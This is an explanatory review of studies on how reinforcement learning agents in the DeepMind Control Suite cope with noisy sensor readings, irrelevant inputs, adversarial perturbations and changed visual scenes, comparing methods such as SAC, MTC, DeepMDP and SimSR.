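Total correlation, C, measures how much shorter a description becomes when a sequence is encoded as a whole instead of item by item. If two coin tosses always match, the second adds nothing to the description and C is one bit, while independent tosses give a C of zero. A steady gait has a high total correlation because each stride is predictable from the last, and a gait full of small corrections has a lower total correlation.

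Nobody can compute C exactly for a neural network agent, so You and colleagues work with a lower bound. Two extra networks learn to predict the next representation and the next action from the history so far. At each step the agent earns

α [log( q(zₜ₊₁ | history) / f(zₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) ) + log( q(aₜ | history) / π(aₜ | sₜ) )]

where q stands for the predictions, f for the encoder and π for the policy. The reward is higher when the encoder and policy do what the history suggests. The rest of the algorithm is SAC. In the settings for state-based Control Suite tasks, the action term has a weight of one millionth and the representation term has nearly all the rest. Even so, agents trained without the action term were less robust to noisy readings on Walker Stand, a task in which the walker only has to stay upright.

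The main test was zero-shot. You and colleagues trained 20 agents per method on each of eight tasks, for a million clean steps, and then ran 30 episodes per agent at each noise level from σ = 0.02 to σ = 0.1. MTC had the highest average score under noise. That average, however, comes from returns divided by the best method's return on each task, and they publish it as a curve, without a table of losses for each task. Since the division doesn't bring all methods to the same starting point, their clean returns matter:

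| Task | MTC, clean | SAC, clean | SAC as share of the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 933 | 683 | 73% |
| Quadruped Walk | 944 | 738 | 78% |
| Acrobot Swingup | 184 | 154 | 84% |
| Cheetah Run | 874 | 811 | 93% |
| Finger Spin | 985 | 955 | 97% |
| Walker Run | 790 | 767 | 97% |
| Walker Walk | 967 | 962 | 99% |
| Walker Stand | 983 | 985 | 100% |

Without noise, SAC averages about 90% of the best clean return and MTC almost exactly 100%. If noise reduced both returns by the same fraction, MTC would stay ahead at every σ without being more robust. A lead for MTC on the published curve is therefore good evidence that it gets a higher return under noise, which may be what a user cares about, but weak evidence that it loses a smaller fraction of its return.

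You and colleagues point out that extra noise may do moderate harm to an undisturbed policy, more to one that is already struggling, and none to one that has already failed. They therefore looked separately at Walker Stand, where MTC, SAC and a related method called RPC have returns within five points of each other before noise is added. MTC kept more of its return than the other two under strong noise. They also varied how much predictability they required. Requiring more made the agents more robust without changing their noise-free return on this task. This comparison is better evidence than the eight-task average because hardly anything else differed between the agents.

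The advantage doesn't appear on every task. On Cheetah Run, MTC was only comparable to SAC under noisy readings. If their returns were similar, MTC lost more, because it scored 63 points higher without noise. You and colleagues also describe the results as comparable on eight robot-arm tasks with reading noise of 0.05. MTC succeeded far more often at opening a drawer (45% against 13% for SAC) but less often at sliding back a plate (29% against 46%). The evidence reasonably supports the robustness claim for one standing task but doesn't yet settle it for noisy readings in general.

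### What if the noise is there during training?

Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP with Gaussian noise at several levels and tested each agent at several levels. Scores fell to nearly zero as soon as the training readings contained noise, though in principle training with noise should help. At σ = 1, for example, the linear controller would learn a gain of 0.62 instead of 1 and perform better.

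The near-zero scores must come from a failure of learning, not from information lost to noise. The policy that an agent learns from clean readings is also available to an agent that trains on noisy ones, so if learning worked perfectly, the noise-trained agent would do at least as well under that noise as the clean-trained one. Longer training didn't obviously help. In tests with noise in the physics, Glossop and colleagues extended PPO's training from one million to two million steps, and the agents trained with noise got worse.

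Gu and colleagues saw the reverse on HalfCheetah, where PPO's return fell faster when the noise appeared only in the test. Both results can be right, because noise in training lets the policy adapt but also spoils the data it learns from. On the cart-pole, clean-trained agents already coped well with Gaussian noise in their readings, so they had little to gain from adapting. The clean-trained cheetah lost 84% of its return at σ = 0.10, so it had far more to gain. This probably explains much of the difference, though the bodies and the ranges of noise differ too.

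In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) studied how noise disrupts learning by training SAC for a million steps on three Control Suite tasks with noise of up to σ = 0.05 in the readings. Even mild noise did serious harm on the two harder tasks, quadruped running and humanoid walking. They present this as confirming Glossop and colleagues' result that noise does more damage in training than in testing. But they only compare agents trained at different noise levels and don't test clean-trained agents under noise, so their experiment shows that noise hinders learning, not that it does more damage there than in testing.

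In the four-legged task at σ = 0.05, the critic's value estimates diverged. Rewards there are at most 1, and a reward t steps ahead is weighted by 0.99ᵗ, so no state can be worth more than 100, excluding SAC's bonus for randomness. The critic's estimates can still rise far above 100 because it is trained partly on its own estimates of later states, and the actor is trained to choose actions the critic rates highly, including those it overrates. Noise made this divergence more likely. On the humanoid task, the agents failed even though the estimates did not diverge.

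A slower problem is loss of plasticity, meaning that a network becomes worse at learning anything new. Bordne and Biedenkapp measured it by giving the critic a small artificial task during training and recording how much of the error it could remove in a fixed number of steps. On the four-legged task, noise left more critics hardly able to learn. On Walker Run, the easiest of the three tasks, noise instead kept the critics more adaptable, perhaps because it stopped agents from settling too early on a simple gait.

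The remedy that worked best was to replace the actor and critic with freshly initialised networks every 200,000 steps and let them relearn from the stored experience. These resets raised returns on the two harder tasks. Across all three tasks combined, their relative advantage grew with the noise, but on the humanoid task it had disappeared by σ = 0.05. Resets don't add information to the readings, so missing information can't have caused the part of the loss that they recover.

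The choice of critic also affects how much noise hurts performance. *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compares critics that estimate only the average future reward with distributional critics, which estimate how likely each possible amount is. An ordinary critic trains on squared error, so a reading that makes its estimate ten times further off makes the correction ten times larger. The distributional method C51 sorts future reward into a fixed number of bins and learns a probability for each. Because these probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the size of the correction is limited however noisy the reading.

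Their tests mostly support this. With σ = 0.05 during training on a cart-pole task, the ordinary method DQN kept 44% of its clean return and C51 kept 67%, averaged over 200 runs. On the Atari game Breakout, the same σ reduced DQN's return to about zero, while C51 kept 89%. At σ = 0.01 on Breakout, C51 scored 147% of its clean return. Sun and colleagues suggest that a little noise encouraged useful exploration, but they did only three Breakout runs, so the gain may be due to chance.

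### Why the same σ means different things for different sensors

All of these studies use the same σ for readings with different units and ranges, which was also a problem with the walker. The choice of unit therefore affects how severe the noise is. On the cart-pole, an error of 0.1 in the angle is nearly six degrees if the angle is in radians, but only a tenth of a degree if it is in degrees.

Suppose that a runner's torso height varies by about 0.05 metres during a stride and the speed of a leg joint by about 5 radians per second, both as standard deviations. Noise of σ = 0.05 then accounts for half of the variance in the height readings but barely affects the speed readings, where it accounts for 0.01% of the variance. Bordne and Biedenkapp list the use of one noise level for every reading among the main limitations of their study, and call for benchmarks that scale the noise to the normal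 size of each signal.

Setting each σᵢ to, say, 5% of its reading's normal variation would make the test independent of units, but it wouldn't make the errors equally harmful. If a policy near some posture behaves roughly like a linear controller with gain kᵢ on reading i, the error in its action has variance

k₁²σ₁² + k₂²σ₂² + … + kₙ²σₙ²

and readings with large gains dominate the sum. Two agents with the same clean return may rely on different readings, and the same noise will then hurt them differently. To find out which readings matter, a tester can disturb them one at a time.

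This also limits comparisons between papers. PPO's 84% loss on HalfCheetah at 0.10 and the near-collapse of a four-legged runner at 0.05 don't show which body is more sensitive, because the readings differ in number, units and range. Training programs also often rescale the readings, and the effect of the noise depends on whether it is added before or after that step.

### What can filtering, memory and noisy training recover?

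For the linear controller, the possible improvement can be calculated exactly. At σ = 1, lowering the gain from 1 to 0.62 reduces V from 2 to 1.62. No filter can improve on this, even with a perfect record of every past reading. A controller that makes the best use of its past readings always aims to bring the body exactly to the target, so it always predicts that the next position will be zero, and the history adds nothing to that prediction. The remaining loss, 0.62 above the clean optimum, is due to the missing information.

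Memory helps more when a body has momentum, because its speed can be estimated from successive positions. If a position sensor has an error of 0.01 metres and takes a reading every 0.025 seconds, the difference between two consecutive readings gives the speed to within about 0.57 metres per second. Readings ten steps apart give it to within 0.057 metres per second if the speed stays constant between them. A running leg constantly changes speed, which is why the filter described earlier includes a motion prediction.

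Past readings are redundant when the current reading already contains the full state, so a noise-free test can't show the benefit of memory. In one such test, on Finger Spin, You et al. found that SAC scored 951 with a history of past readings and 955 without it. ATLA-SA-PPO's lead under disturbed observations suggests that memory helps once readings are unreliable, but its adversary and its stability penalty could also account for the lead.

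Training with noise can recover much of the lost performance if the agent still learns well, though mainly against errors that resemble those in training. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026), a simulated robot hand learned to fit objects together with a random error of 1 centimetre along each axis in its estimates of the objects' positions. Its performance stayed above 60% when the error grew to 3 centimetres. Adding a constant offset was worse. In a task with a syringe, large offsets made the policy perform worse than one that received no position estimates and relied on the hand's own joint readings. The same happens in the linear controller, where no choice of gain removes the offset.

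### Random noise and the worst case

Gaussian noise is a poor guide to the worst case because it favours no direction. HalfCheetah has 17 readings, so the errors at one step form a vector in 17 dimensions, with length L. Suppose the policy is most sensitive to errors in one direction, such as those that make the torso appear lower and further forward than it is. The squares of the vector's 17 components add up to L² and, with no direction favoured, each square averages L²/17. The typical component along the harmful direction is therefore L/√17, or about 0.24L. Fewer than 2% of random vectors have a component above 0.5L in that direction, and only about one in five million has one above 0.9L.

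At every step, an adversary can put an error of the full size L where it does the most damage. It can also repeat the same error until the body is off balance, whereas random errors keep changing direction. An agent that passes a Gaussian test might therefore fail under adversarial errors no larger than those in the test. Gu and colleagues used a language model as a makeshift adversary to disturb the readings of a four-legged body within a set range, and PPO lost more performance than it did under random noise from the same range.

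Sun and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on the cart-pole, again with the noise present during training. Their adversary used three steps of gradient search to find harmful errors and could change each reading by at most ε. The table gives retention for DQN, C51 and another distributional method, QR-DQN.

| Method | Random, σ = 0.05 | Adversarial, ε = 0.05 | Random, σ = 0.1 | Adversarial, ε = 0.1 |
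|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 44.2% | 34.8% | 28.6% | 18.6% |
| QR-DQN | 54.5% | 26.0% | 43.4% | 24.8% |
| C51 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 47.3% | 70.6% |

DQN and QR-DQN lost more to the adversary than to Gaussian noise, even though about a third of Gaussian errors are larger than σ and the adversary's errors never exceed ε. C51 lost less to the adversary, perhaps partly because of those large Gaussian errors. The three-step search may also have missed the errors that would hurt C51 most. An attack shows only that performance can fall at least this far, so neither C51's 70.6% nor a good score under Gaussian noise guarantees that other errors wouldn't do more damage.

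The adversary's advantage over random noise should grow with the number of inputs, because a random error spreads over more directions that do little harm. The cart-pole agent receives four readings, while a Breakout agent receives thousands of pixels. In Breakout, DQN kept 59% of its clean return under random noise with σ = 0.01, but 30% under adversarial changes of at most 0.0005, one-twentieth of σ.

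## Why do agents tolerate many irrelevant noisy inputs?

A HalfCheetah agent trained without noise lost 84% of its return when its readings had noise of σ = 0.10, which was also the highest level You and colleagues used in their tests of noisy readings. But Luo and colleagues trained SAC agents that scored 920 on Walker Walk with 32 additional inputs of pure noise at σ = 8. These agents tolerated much larger noise because it came through separate inputs, which left the true readings exact, and because it was present throughout training, so they could learn to ignore it.

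### A weight of zero removes any amount of noise

The linear controller shows the difference. Suppose that its reading of the position x is now exact, but that it also receives m irrelevant inputs, each with standard deviation σ, and gives each of them a weight v:

u = -kx - v(ξ₁ + … + ξₘ)

With k = 1, the variance of the body's position is

V = 1 + mσ²v²

Setting v to zero lowers V to its clean optimum of 1, whatever σ is. This doesn't work for noise in the position reading itself, because the gain k multiplies the position and the error together. Setting k to zero would remove the error, but the controller would no longer respond to the position.

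A neural network's weights start at small random values, and training has to shrink the useless ones. With 32 inputs at σ = 8, weights of 0.1 would give V = 21.5, and even weights of 0.01 would give 1.20. At σ = 0.2, weights of 0.1 raise V only to 1.01. When the noise is stronger, training therefore has to bring the useless weights closer to zero, even though the inputs contain the same information about the body.

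This also explains why the noise has to be present during training. If the extra inputs were fixed at zero in training, they would have no effect on the output, so their weights would stay at their random starting values. The agent would then probably do badly if the noise were switched on in testing. Luo and colleagues ran ID tests, with the same noise in training and testing, so their results don't show how an agent copes with irrelevant noise that first appears in testing.

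### More noise and more inputs

Luo and colleagues tested agents on 20 state-based Control Suite tasks, with 12 seeds for each combination of task, method and noise. In one series, they fixed the number of irrelevant inputs at 32 and raised σ from 0.2 to 8. In the other, they fixed σ at 1 and raised the number of irrelevant inputs from 2 to 128. For comparison, the walker has 24 real readings.

Besides SAC and DeepMDP, they tested five methods that learn a behavioural metric, a measure of how differently two situations will play out. These are DBC, DBC-normed, MICo, SimSR and RAP (unrelated to the adversarial RAP that Glossop and colleagues tested). Averaging the published returns over the 20 tasks gives:

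| Method | 32 inputs, σ = 0.2 | 32 inputs, σ = 8 | 2 inputs, σ = 1 | 128 inputs, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 683 | 502 | 701 | 568 |
| DeepMDP | 664 | 506 | 668 | 613 |
| DBC | 429 | 304 | 446 | 328 |
| DBC-normed | 658 | 642 | 663 | 651 |
| MICo | 618 | 552 | 628 | 530 |
| RAP | 572 | 469 | 559 | 496 |
| SimSR | 834 | 843 | 821 | 846 |

A fortyfold increase in σ reduced SAC's average return by 27% but did not reduce SimSR's. These comparisons are relative to mild noise, because the state-based experiments had no noise-free condition.

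SAC's results differed widely between tasks, which its average does not show. On eight of the 20 tasks it lost at most about 5%, as on Walker Walk, where its score fell from 947 to 920. On seven it lost more than half. The clearest comparison is between Cartpole Swingup and its sparse version, which have the same body, readings and noise. In the sparse version, the agent earns reward only while the pole is nearly upright and the cart is near the centre. When σ rose from 0.2 to 8, SAC's score fell from 867 to 858 on the ordinary task and from 824 to 0 on the sparse one.

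SAC can evidently pick out the pole's angle from very strong noise if it gets enough feedback. Its encoder learns only through the critic, which learns from rewards. Until the agent finds some reward by chance, nothing distinguishes useful inputs from useless ones. Strong noise probably kept the agents on the sparse-reward task from ever finding any.

The number of irrelevant inputs also seems to matter, even when their total variance is the same. In the linear controller, the harm from noise is proportional to mσ², the number of inputs times the noise variance. This is 128 both for 32 inputs at σ = 2 and for 128 inputs at σ = 1, yet SAC averaged 638 with the 32 inputs and 568 with the 128. One possible reason is that with more inputs, at least one is more likely to correlate with the reward by chance. Over 100 independent samples, an irrelevant input typically has a chance correlation of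 about 0.1 with the reward. The probability that at least one input exceeds 0.2 in magnitude is about 9% with 2 inputs, 77% with 32 and over 99% with 128. More experience shrinks these false correlations, but an agent may already have begun to act on them.

### When every input carries some of the noise

So far the agent could solve its problem by dropping inputs. In *Understanding Effectiveness of Learning Behavioral Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues removed that option with a random projection, the mixing test described earlier, in which the agent receives x = A(s, ξ) for a random invertible matrix A. Each training run uses a single A, so the agent has only one mixture to undo.

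Here is an example with one state number and one noise number. If the rows of A are (1, 2) and (1, 3), then

x₁ = s + 2ξ and x₂ = s + 3ξ

and inverting A gives

s = 3x₁ - 2x₂

If s = 0.5 and ξ = 8, the agent receives 16.5 and 24.5, and 3 × 16.5 - 2 × 24.5 = 0.5.

Now the weights have to be almost exactly right for the noise to cancel. If training produces a weight of 3.03 instead of 3, the inputs 16.5 and 24.5 give an output of 0.995, about twice the true value. This small error also leaves noise in the output with a standard deviation of 0.06σ, which is 0.012 at σ = 0.2 and 0.48 at σ = 8.

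Luo and colleagues ran this test on six tasks with 32 noise numbers and the same range of σ. Every agent's return dropped sharply as σ grew, though DeepMDP and SimSR held up better than the others. Missing information can't explain the drop, since A⁻¹ recovers the state exactly. The size of the network can't explain it either. The first layer already multiplies the inputs by a matrix of weights, so a network that solves the clean task could absorb A⁻¹ into that layer and behave exactly as before. Training therefore failed to find suitable weights even though they existed.

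Part of this gap probably comes from how networks learn. In a simple linear model, gradient descent learns fastest along the combinations of inputs that vary most. If s has a standard deviation of 1 and σ = 8, the noisiest combination of x₁ and x₂ has about 11,000 times the variance of the quietest, which is almost exactly the combination that recovers s. Without mixing, the ratio would be 64. Luo and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, which adapts each weight's step size separately. This helps when inputs have different scales, but much less when the noise is mixed into all of them.

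### What could teach an encoder to ignore noise?

Reward alone can give the encoder too little to learn from, so many methods add another training signal. Behavioural metrics, for example, are based on bisimulation. Two observations are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to situations that are also bisimilar. The slides by Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can only move right. Two observations one step from the end are bisimilar if the last move earns the same reward in both, however different they look. Observations two steps from the end can then be compared in the same way, and so on backwards.

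A bisimulation metric replaces this yes-or-no test with a distance:

d(x, y) = maxₐ [ |R(x, a) - R(y, a)| + γ W(P(x, a), P(y, a)) ]

Here R is the reward, P is the distribution of the next observation and γ is a discount slightly below 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average d that can be achieved by pairing up the possible next observations. Since d appears on both sides of the equation, the calculation starts with all distances at zero and updates them repeatedly until they settle.

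Two observations with the same s but different ξ have equal rewards for every action, and their possible successors can be paired so that both members of each pair share the same next s. The distance between the two observations therefore stays at zero in every round, and an encoder that reproduced these distances would ignore the distractor completely. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021), which introduced DBC-normed, presents this as the metric's appeal, since collapsing functionally similar states together promotes invariance to distractors.

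Practical methods lose part of that guarantee. A maximum over continuous actions is too hard to compute, so they compare only what the current policy would do. Suppose two actions are equally good in the long run but one earns its reward sooner. A policy swayed by the noise might choose one action at x and the other at y, even though the state is the same. The immediate rewards then differ, so the metric gives the two observations a non-zero distance. Luo and colleagues prove that the distance is zero if the policy already ignores the noise, but the metric was meant to help the policy learn to do that. MICo departs further from the theory because it pairs successors at random, so an observation can have a non-zero distance even from itself.

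Self-prediction asks for less. With φ for the encoder and P for a learned predictor, it minimises

-log P(φ(x′) | φ(x), a)

Joint angles and speeds can help predict the next representation, while noise drawn afresh at each step can't. The encoder learns from this prediction task at every step, including those without reward. A constant representation would be perfectly predictable, but the critic couldn't use it to distinguish good situations from bad ones.

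In a post about their study, Luo and colleagues suggest that compression also helps, since an encoder with fewer outputs than inputs has to discard some information. This can only be part of the answer, because when the walker has 56 inputs, 32 of them irrelevant, the study's usual encoder reduces them only to 50 numbers.

Layer normalisation changes the network instead of adding a goal. It takes the encoder's output ψ, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation:

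LayerNorm(ψ) = α × (ψ - mean) / standard deviation + β

where α and β are learned. Before α and β come in, the vectors (1, 2, 3, 6) and (10, 20, 30, 60) both become (-1.07, -0.53, 0, 1.60). Large noise can inflate the encoder's raw output, but the actor and critic still receive numbers of a familiar size. The slides by Luo and colleagues suggest that this keeps the representation and the size of the training updates stable. It doesn't separate signal from noise, however. A vector that is mostly noise before normalisation is mostly noise afterwards.

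### Which of them helped?

Luo and colleagues chose six tasks, from easy to hard, and trained every method with and without layer normalisation on the encoder's output. They used the strongest noise from their main experiments, 32 inputs at σ = 8. The averages over the six tasks are:

| Method | Self-prediction | Metric | Without layer normalisation | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | No | 435 | 546 |
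| DeepMDP | Yes | No | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | No | Yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | Yes | 776 | 772 |

Self-prediction and normalisation work much better together than apart. Normalisation alone raised SAC's score by about 110 points. Without normalisation, DeepMDP, which adds self-prediction and reward prediction to SAC, did worse than SAC, but it did far better with normalisation. SimSR gained nothing from layer normalisation, probably because it already scales every representation to length 1.

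The metric seems to matter much less. DBC trains its encoder on the same losses as DeepMDP plus a metric loss, yet with layer normalisation it averaged 312 against DeepMDP's 790. Its updates also took 1.76 times as long as SAC's, compared with 1.42 times for DeepMDP. SimSR is the one metric method that did very well, but DeepMDP with layer normalisation matched it without a metric. When Luo and colleagues removed self-prediction from a basic version of SimSR, it performed markedly worse.

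Normalisation didn't always help. On Walker Run it raised DeepMDP's score from 348 to 776 but lowered SAC's from 635 to 535, and the 95% intervals for SAC's two scores don't overlap. DeepMDP's gain on this task can't be mainly due to better noise filtering, because without normalisation it scored only 368 even at σ = 0.2. Finger Turn Hard, in which a simulated finger rotates an object to a target angle, gives better evidence that normalisation helps DeepMDP filter noise. DeepMDP's score on that task fell from 846 at σ = 0.2 to 168 at σ = 8, and normalisation raised it to 926.

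Returns can't isolate the metric's contribution, because several losses train the encoder at once. Luo and colleagues therefore used the separate encoder described earlier, which learns from data that a SAC agent collects. They added layer normalisation to the agent, trained the encoder on the metric loss alone and measured the encoder's denoising factor. For metric methods that need a model of what happens next, they trained one on the encoder's output but didn't let the model's errors change the encoder.

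Training with the metric loss helped the encoder filter out some of the noise, but self-prediction alone did better. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not help, and adding reward prediction helped little. Layer normalisation substantially improved the encoders trained by self-prediction but made only a modest difference to those trained with a metric loss. MICo scored rather low, as expected of a metric in which the distance between an observation and itself can be greater than zero.

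This is fairly strong evidence against the usual explanation of why metric methods cope with distractors, at least for independent noise on these six tasks. It is weaker evidence against metrics themselves, because all the methods rely on approximations and Luo and colleagues took most of their settings from work on pixel-based tasks. A metric might also arrange the remaining information so that control is easier. The denoising factor would not measure this, but DBC's returns show no sign of it.

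### Does the same hold on Walker Stand?

You and colleagues also tested irrelevant inputs on one task, Walker Stand, by adding Gaussian inputs that the agent could not influence. They compared MTC, their method that rewards predictable behaviour, with SAC and RPC over ten seeds. MTC earned significantly higher returns than either. They describe this as robustness to spurious correlations, the chance correlations that can make an irrelevant input look useful.

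MTC's bonus plausibly helps for much the same reason as self-prediction, because a representation full of fresh noise would be hard to predict. You and colleagues list the experiment among their zero-shot tests, but a network has a fixed number of inputs, so the extra inputs must also have been present during training. If they were already noisy then, the experiment is an ID test like that of Luo and colleagues, unlike You and colleagues' zero-shot test with noisy readings.

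The two studies give different impressions of SAC. SAC scored between 952 and 969 on Walker Stand in all nine noise settings that Luo and colleagues tried, which leaves other methods little room to do better. Training time may explain part of the difference, since Luo and colleagues measured returns after about two million steps and You and colleagues normally trained for one million. The noise may also differ. Luo and colleagues drew each noise value independently, whereas You and colleagues used a Gaussian transition model, which could make each value depend on the one before. If so, the agent would get fewer independent samples in the same number of steps, and chance correlations would take longer to fade.

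## What happens when an agent trained on a clean scene meets a new one?

The irrelevant inputs in those experiments were present throughout training, so the agents could learn to ignore them. A pixel-based agent trained on the original Control Suite has no chance to learn to ignore changes in the background, light or camera angle, because these stay fixed during training. When they change in a zero-shot test, the return may drop slightly or fall almost to zero, depending on what changed, by how much, and how many things changed at once.

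### How the Distracting Control Suite alters a scene

Stone and colleagues changed only how the simulator draws each frame, not the physics or the rewards. Their suite can move the camera, recolour the objects and replace the background.

The camera can move around the body, rise above it, roll sideways and change its distance. For a camera severity of β, the limits are

largest angle = 90° × β

distance = (1 - 0.5β) to (1 + 1.5β) times the original

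The same angle limit, 18 degrees at β = 0.2, applies to the camera's position around the body, its elevation and its roll. At that setting, the camera's distance varies from 0.9 to 1.3 times the original. In tasks where the camera normally follows the body, such as the walker and cheetah tasks, it stays pointed at the body. In the task with a pole on a cart, it points at the starting position, so the cart can move towards the edge of the picture.

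For colour, the suite draws new red, green and blue values for every object at the start of an episode, each within β of its original value. At β = 0.6, a channel that starts in the middle of its range can take any value.

The new backgrounds come from DAVIS 2017, a public collection of videos, and appear on the distant surface that surrounds the scene. An opaque floor would hide much of the video in some tasks, so Stone and colleagues made the floor wholly or mostly transparent there. They kept it opaque for the walker and the cheetah, where it takes up little of the picture and matters to the task. In the zero-shot test, severity is the weight of the video in a blend:

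new background = β × video + (1 - β) × original background

At β = 0.1, the video is a faint ghost over the familiar background.

### Why 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 are not on one scale

The zero-shot test covered six tasks, with five seeds per task. Agents trained on the clean scene for 500,000 steps, some with SAC and others with QT-Opt, which has no actor and searches for the action with the highest critic value. Both algorithms needed random cropping of training images to learn even the clean tasks well. A single crop per image raised SAC's average clean return from 265 to 836 and QT-Opt's from 372 to 820.

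The best agents lost half their score at a camera severity of 0.2, a colour severity of 0.6, or a background weight somewhere below 0.1. Whether the disturbance stayed fixed during an episode or kept moving made no clear difference. This is plausible for a zero-shot test, since the agent learns nothing during it and a still background is as unfamiliar as a moving one.

Tolerating a severity three times higher for colour than for camera position doesn't mean that agents tolerate three times as much change, because the scales use different units. The camera scale is measured in degrees and distances, the colour scale in fractions of a channel's range, and the background scale in shares of a blend. The designers also chose the end points. If a severity of 1 had meant 45 degrees instead of 90, a change of 18 degrees would have counted as 0.4 instead of 0.2.

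Severity also works differently for the background. For the camera and the colours, it sets an upper limit, and the suite draws values uniformly up to it, so a typical episode has about half the maximum change. The background's blending weight applies in full in every episode.

Recolouring and video blending both alter pixel values, so the sizes of their changes can be compared. Blending in a video with a weight of 0.1 changes each channel of a background pixel by at most 0.1, yet it harms the agents at least as much as recolouring objects by up to 0.6. The size of the change in each pixel is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Recolouring an object preserves its outline, while even a faint video adds edges and patches that were absent from the encoder's training images.

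The camera result has a different explanation. At a severity of 1, the camera can end up looking at the walker almost end-on, which hides much of its leg movement. At 18 degrees, hardly any information is lost, because horizontal distances in a side view shrink by only about 5% (cos 18° ≈ 0.95). An 18-degree roll, however, makes an upright walker appear to lean by 18 degrees. If the policy judges lean from the edges of the picture, it will correct a lean that isn't there, just as it would with a constant offset in an angle sensor. The tilt of the floor reveals the true angle, but an agent trained with a level camera never had to use that clue.

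### What if everything changes at once?

Grigsby and Qi had already tested similar changes in 2020. Their version of the Control Suite changes the floor texture, body colour, camera position and lighting, and uses a landscape photograph as the background. They trained agents on the standard scene and tested them in 100 new ones, with three starting positions in each and five training runs per method. The score of an agent trained with random crops fell from 919 to 28 on Walker Walk and from 917 to 7 on Finger Spin.

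They then varied one aspect at a time. The table shows their published returns, averaged over six tasks, for the cropping agent and for one that also learns to reconstruct its input images. Retention is in brackets.

| What changed | Random cropping | Image reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 891 | 646 |
| Lighting | 779 (87%) | 574 (89%) |
| Camera | 528 (59%) | 189 (29%) |
| Body colour | 478 (54%) | 334 (52%) |
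| Floor | 231 (26%) | 89 (14%) |
| Background | 183 (20%) | 89 (14%) |
| Everything | 63 (7%) | 57 (9%) |

Background changes do the most harm here too, closely followed by floor changes. When Grigsby and Qi drew body colours from the full range, the agents lost a little under half their return, which roughly fits the result of Stone and colleagues. The two agents differ most under camera changes, probably because the reconstruction agent, unlike the other, trained without random crops, which shift the picture much as a small camera movement does.

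The near-total failures in the zero-shot test came mainly from the new scenes being unfamiliar, not from their being harder to see in. Grigsby and Qi checked this by training agents from scratch in three altered versions of Walker Walk. The reconstruction agent and CURL, which learns to match different crops of the same image, performed well in all three, so the altered scenes were learnable. The cropping agent collapsed early in one of them.

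Retention understates some of these failures. When everything was changed, all three methods scored about 100 on catching a ball in a cup and between 212 and 233 on balancing a pole. The scores are similar even though the agents are very different, which suggests that an agent earns about this much on each task without useful vision. If so, the cropping agent's 78% loss on the balancing task is as complete a failure as its 97% loss on Walker Walk.

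An encoder's sensitivity to the floor depended on its training images. Grigsby and Qi drew the same pose on hundreds of different floors and passed the pictures through two encoders, one trained on cropped images and the other on cropped images that had also gone through random colour-changing filters. The first encoder's output varied much more. On the ball-catching task with new floors, the agent trained only with crops kept 16% of its return, while the agent trained with crops and colour filters kept 98%.

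### Videos with and without the ground

Many later papers use the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which Hansen and Wang introduced in 2021. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) describes its two video settings. The easy setting draws from 10 videos and keeps the ground from the training scene. The hard setting draws from 100 videos and removes the ground, so only video appears behind the body.

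The number of videos should hardly affect the difficulty for an agent trained on a clean scene, because all of them are new to it. A larger collection mainly makes the average more representative. The hard setting is probably hard largely because the ground is missing.

For the walker and the cheetah, the reward depends on forward speed. The camera travels with the body, so the most direct visual sign of that speed is the ground sliding past. Without it, the agent has to infer its speed from the movement of its legs. The hard setting therefore removes useful information as well as adding a distraction, and part of the loss may remain however well an agent ignores the video.

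RL-ViGen, a benchmark from 2023, adds changes of light and camera position to those of colour and background, and also covers robot arms, navigation and driving. Park and colleagues used seven of its disturbances on the Control Suite, each at two levels:

| Disturbance | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Body colour | Random colour from a preset range | Random colour from a different preset range |
| Background colour | As above | As above |
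| Background video | Video in place of the sky | Video in place of the sky and the ground |
| Camera position | Shift of up to 0.08 length units along each axis | Shift of up to 0.15 |
| Light position | Horizontal angle centred on 30° | Horizontal angle centred on 60° |
| Light colour | Random colour from a preset range | Random colour from a different preset range |
| Moving light | One circle around the body in 400 steps | One circle in 200 steps |

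The gap between easy and hard varies by disturbance. Replacing the ground as well as the sky is a large step. The light's horizontal angle, by contrast, has a standard deviation of about 57 degrees at both levels, so the two ranges overlap heavily. A random hard angle is larger than a random easy one only about 64% of the time.

### How do recent agents score?

Park and colleagues trained ten agents per method on each of six Control Suite tasks and tested them zero-shot under all 14 combinations of disturbance and level. The returns below are averages over all tasks and combinations.

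| Method | Mean return | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 672 |
| Dr. G | 624 | 705 |
| DrQ-v2 | 626 | 740 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 738 |
| HRSSM | 663 | 749 |
| SimGRL | 710 | 808 |
| SVEA | 726 | 816 |
| SRM | 752 | 835 |
| VIGOR | 778 | 857 |

TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 are general-purpose methods that learn a world model, and DrQ-v2 is a standard pixel-based agent that trains on slightly shifted images. None of the three was designed specifically for unfamiliar scenes. The top four methods all alter their training images strongly, for example by blending in photographs. They count as zero-shot because the simulated scene itself stayed clean, but their encoders had already been trained on unusual images.

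VIGOR's lead over SRM is small. The 95% intervals for the two means don't overlap, but both methods score 746 on Cartpole Swingup, one of the six tasks.

A clean return can't exceed 1,000, so TD-MPC2 kept at least 60% of its average return and VIGOR at least 78%. The exact percentages can't be calculated from the published numbers because the clean returns appear only in graphs.

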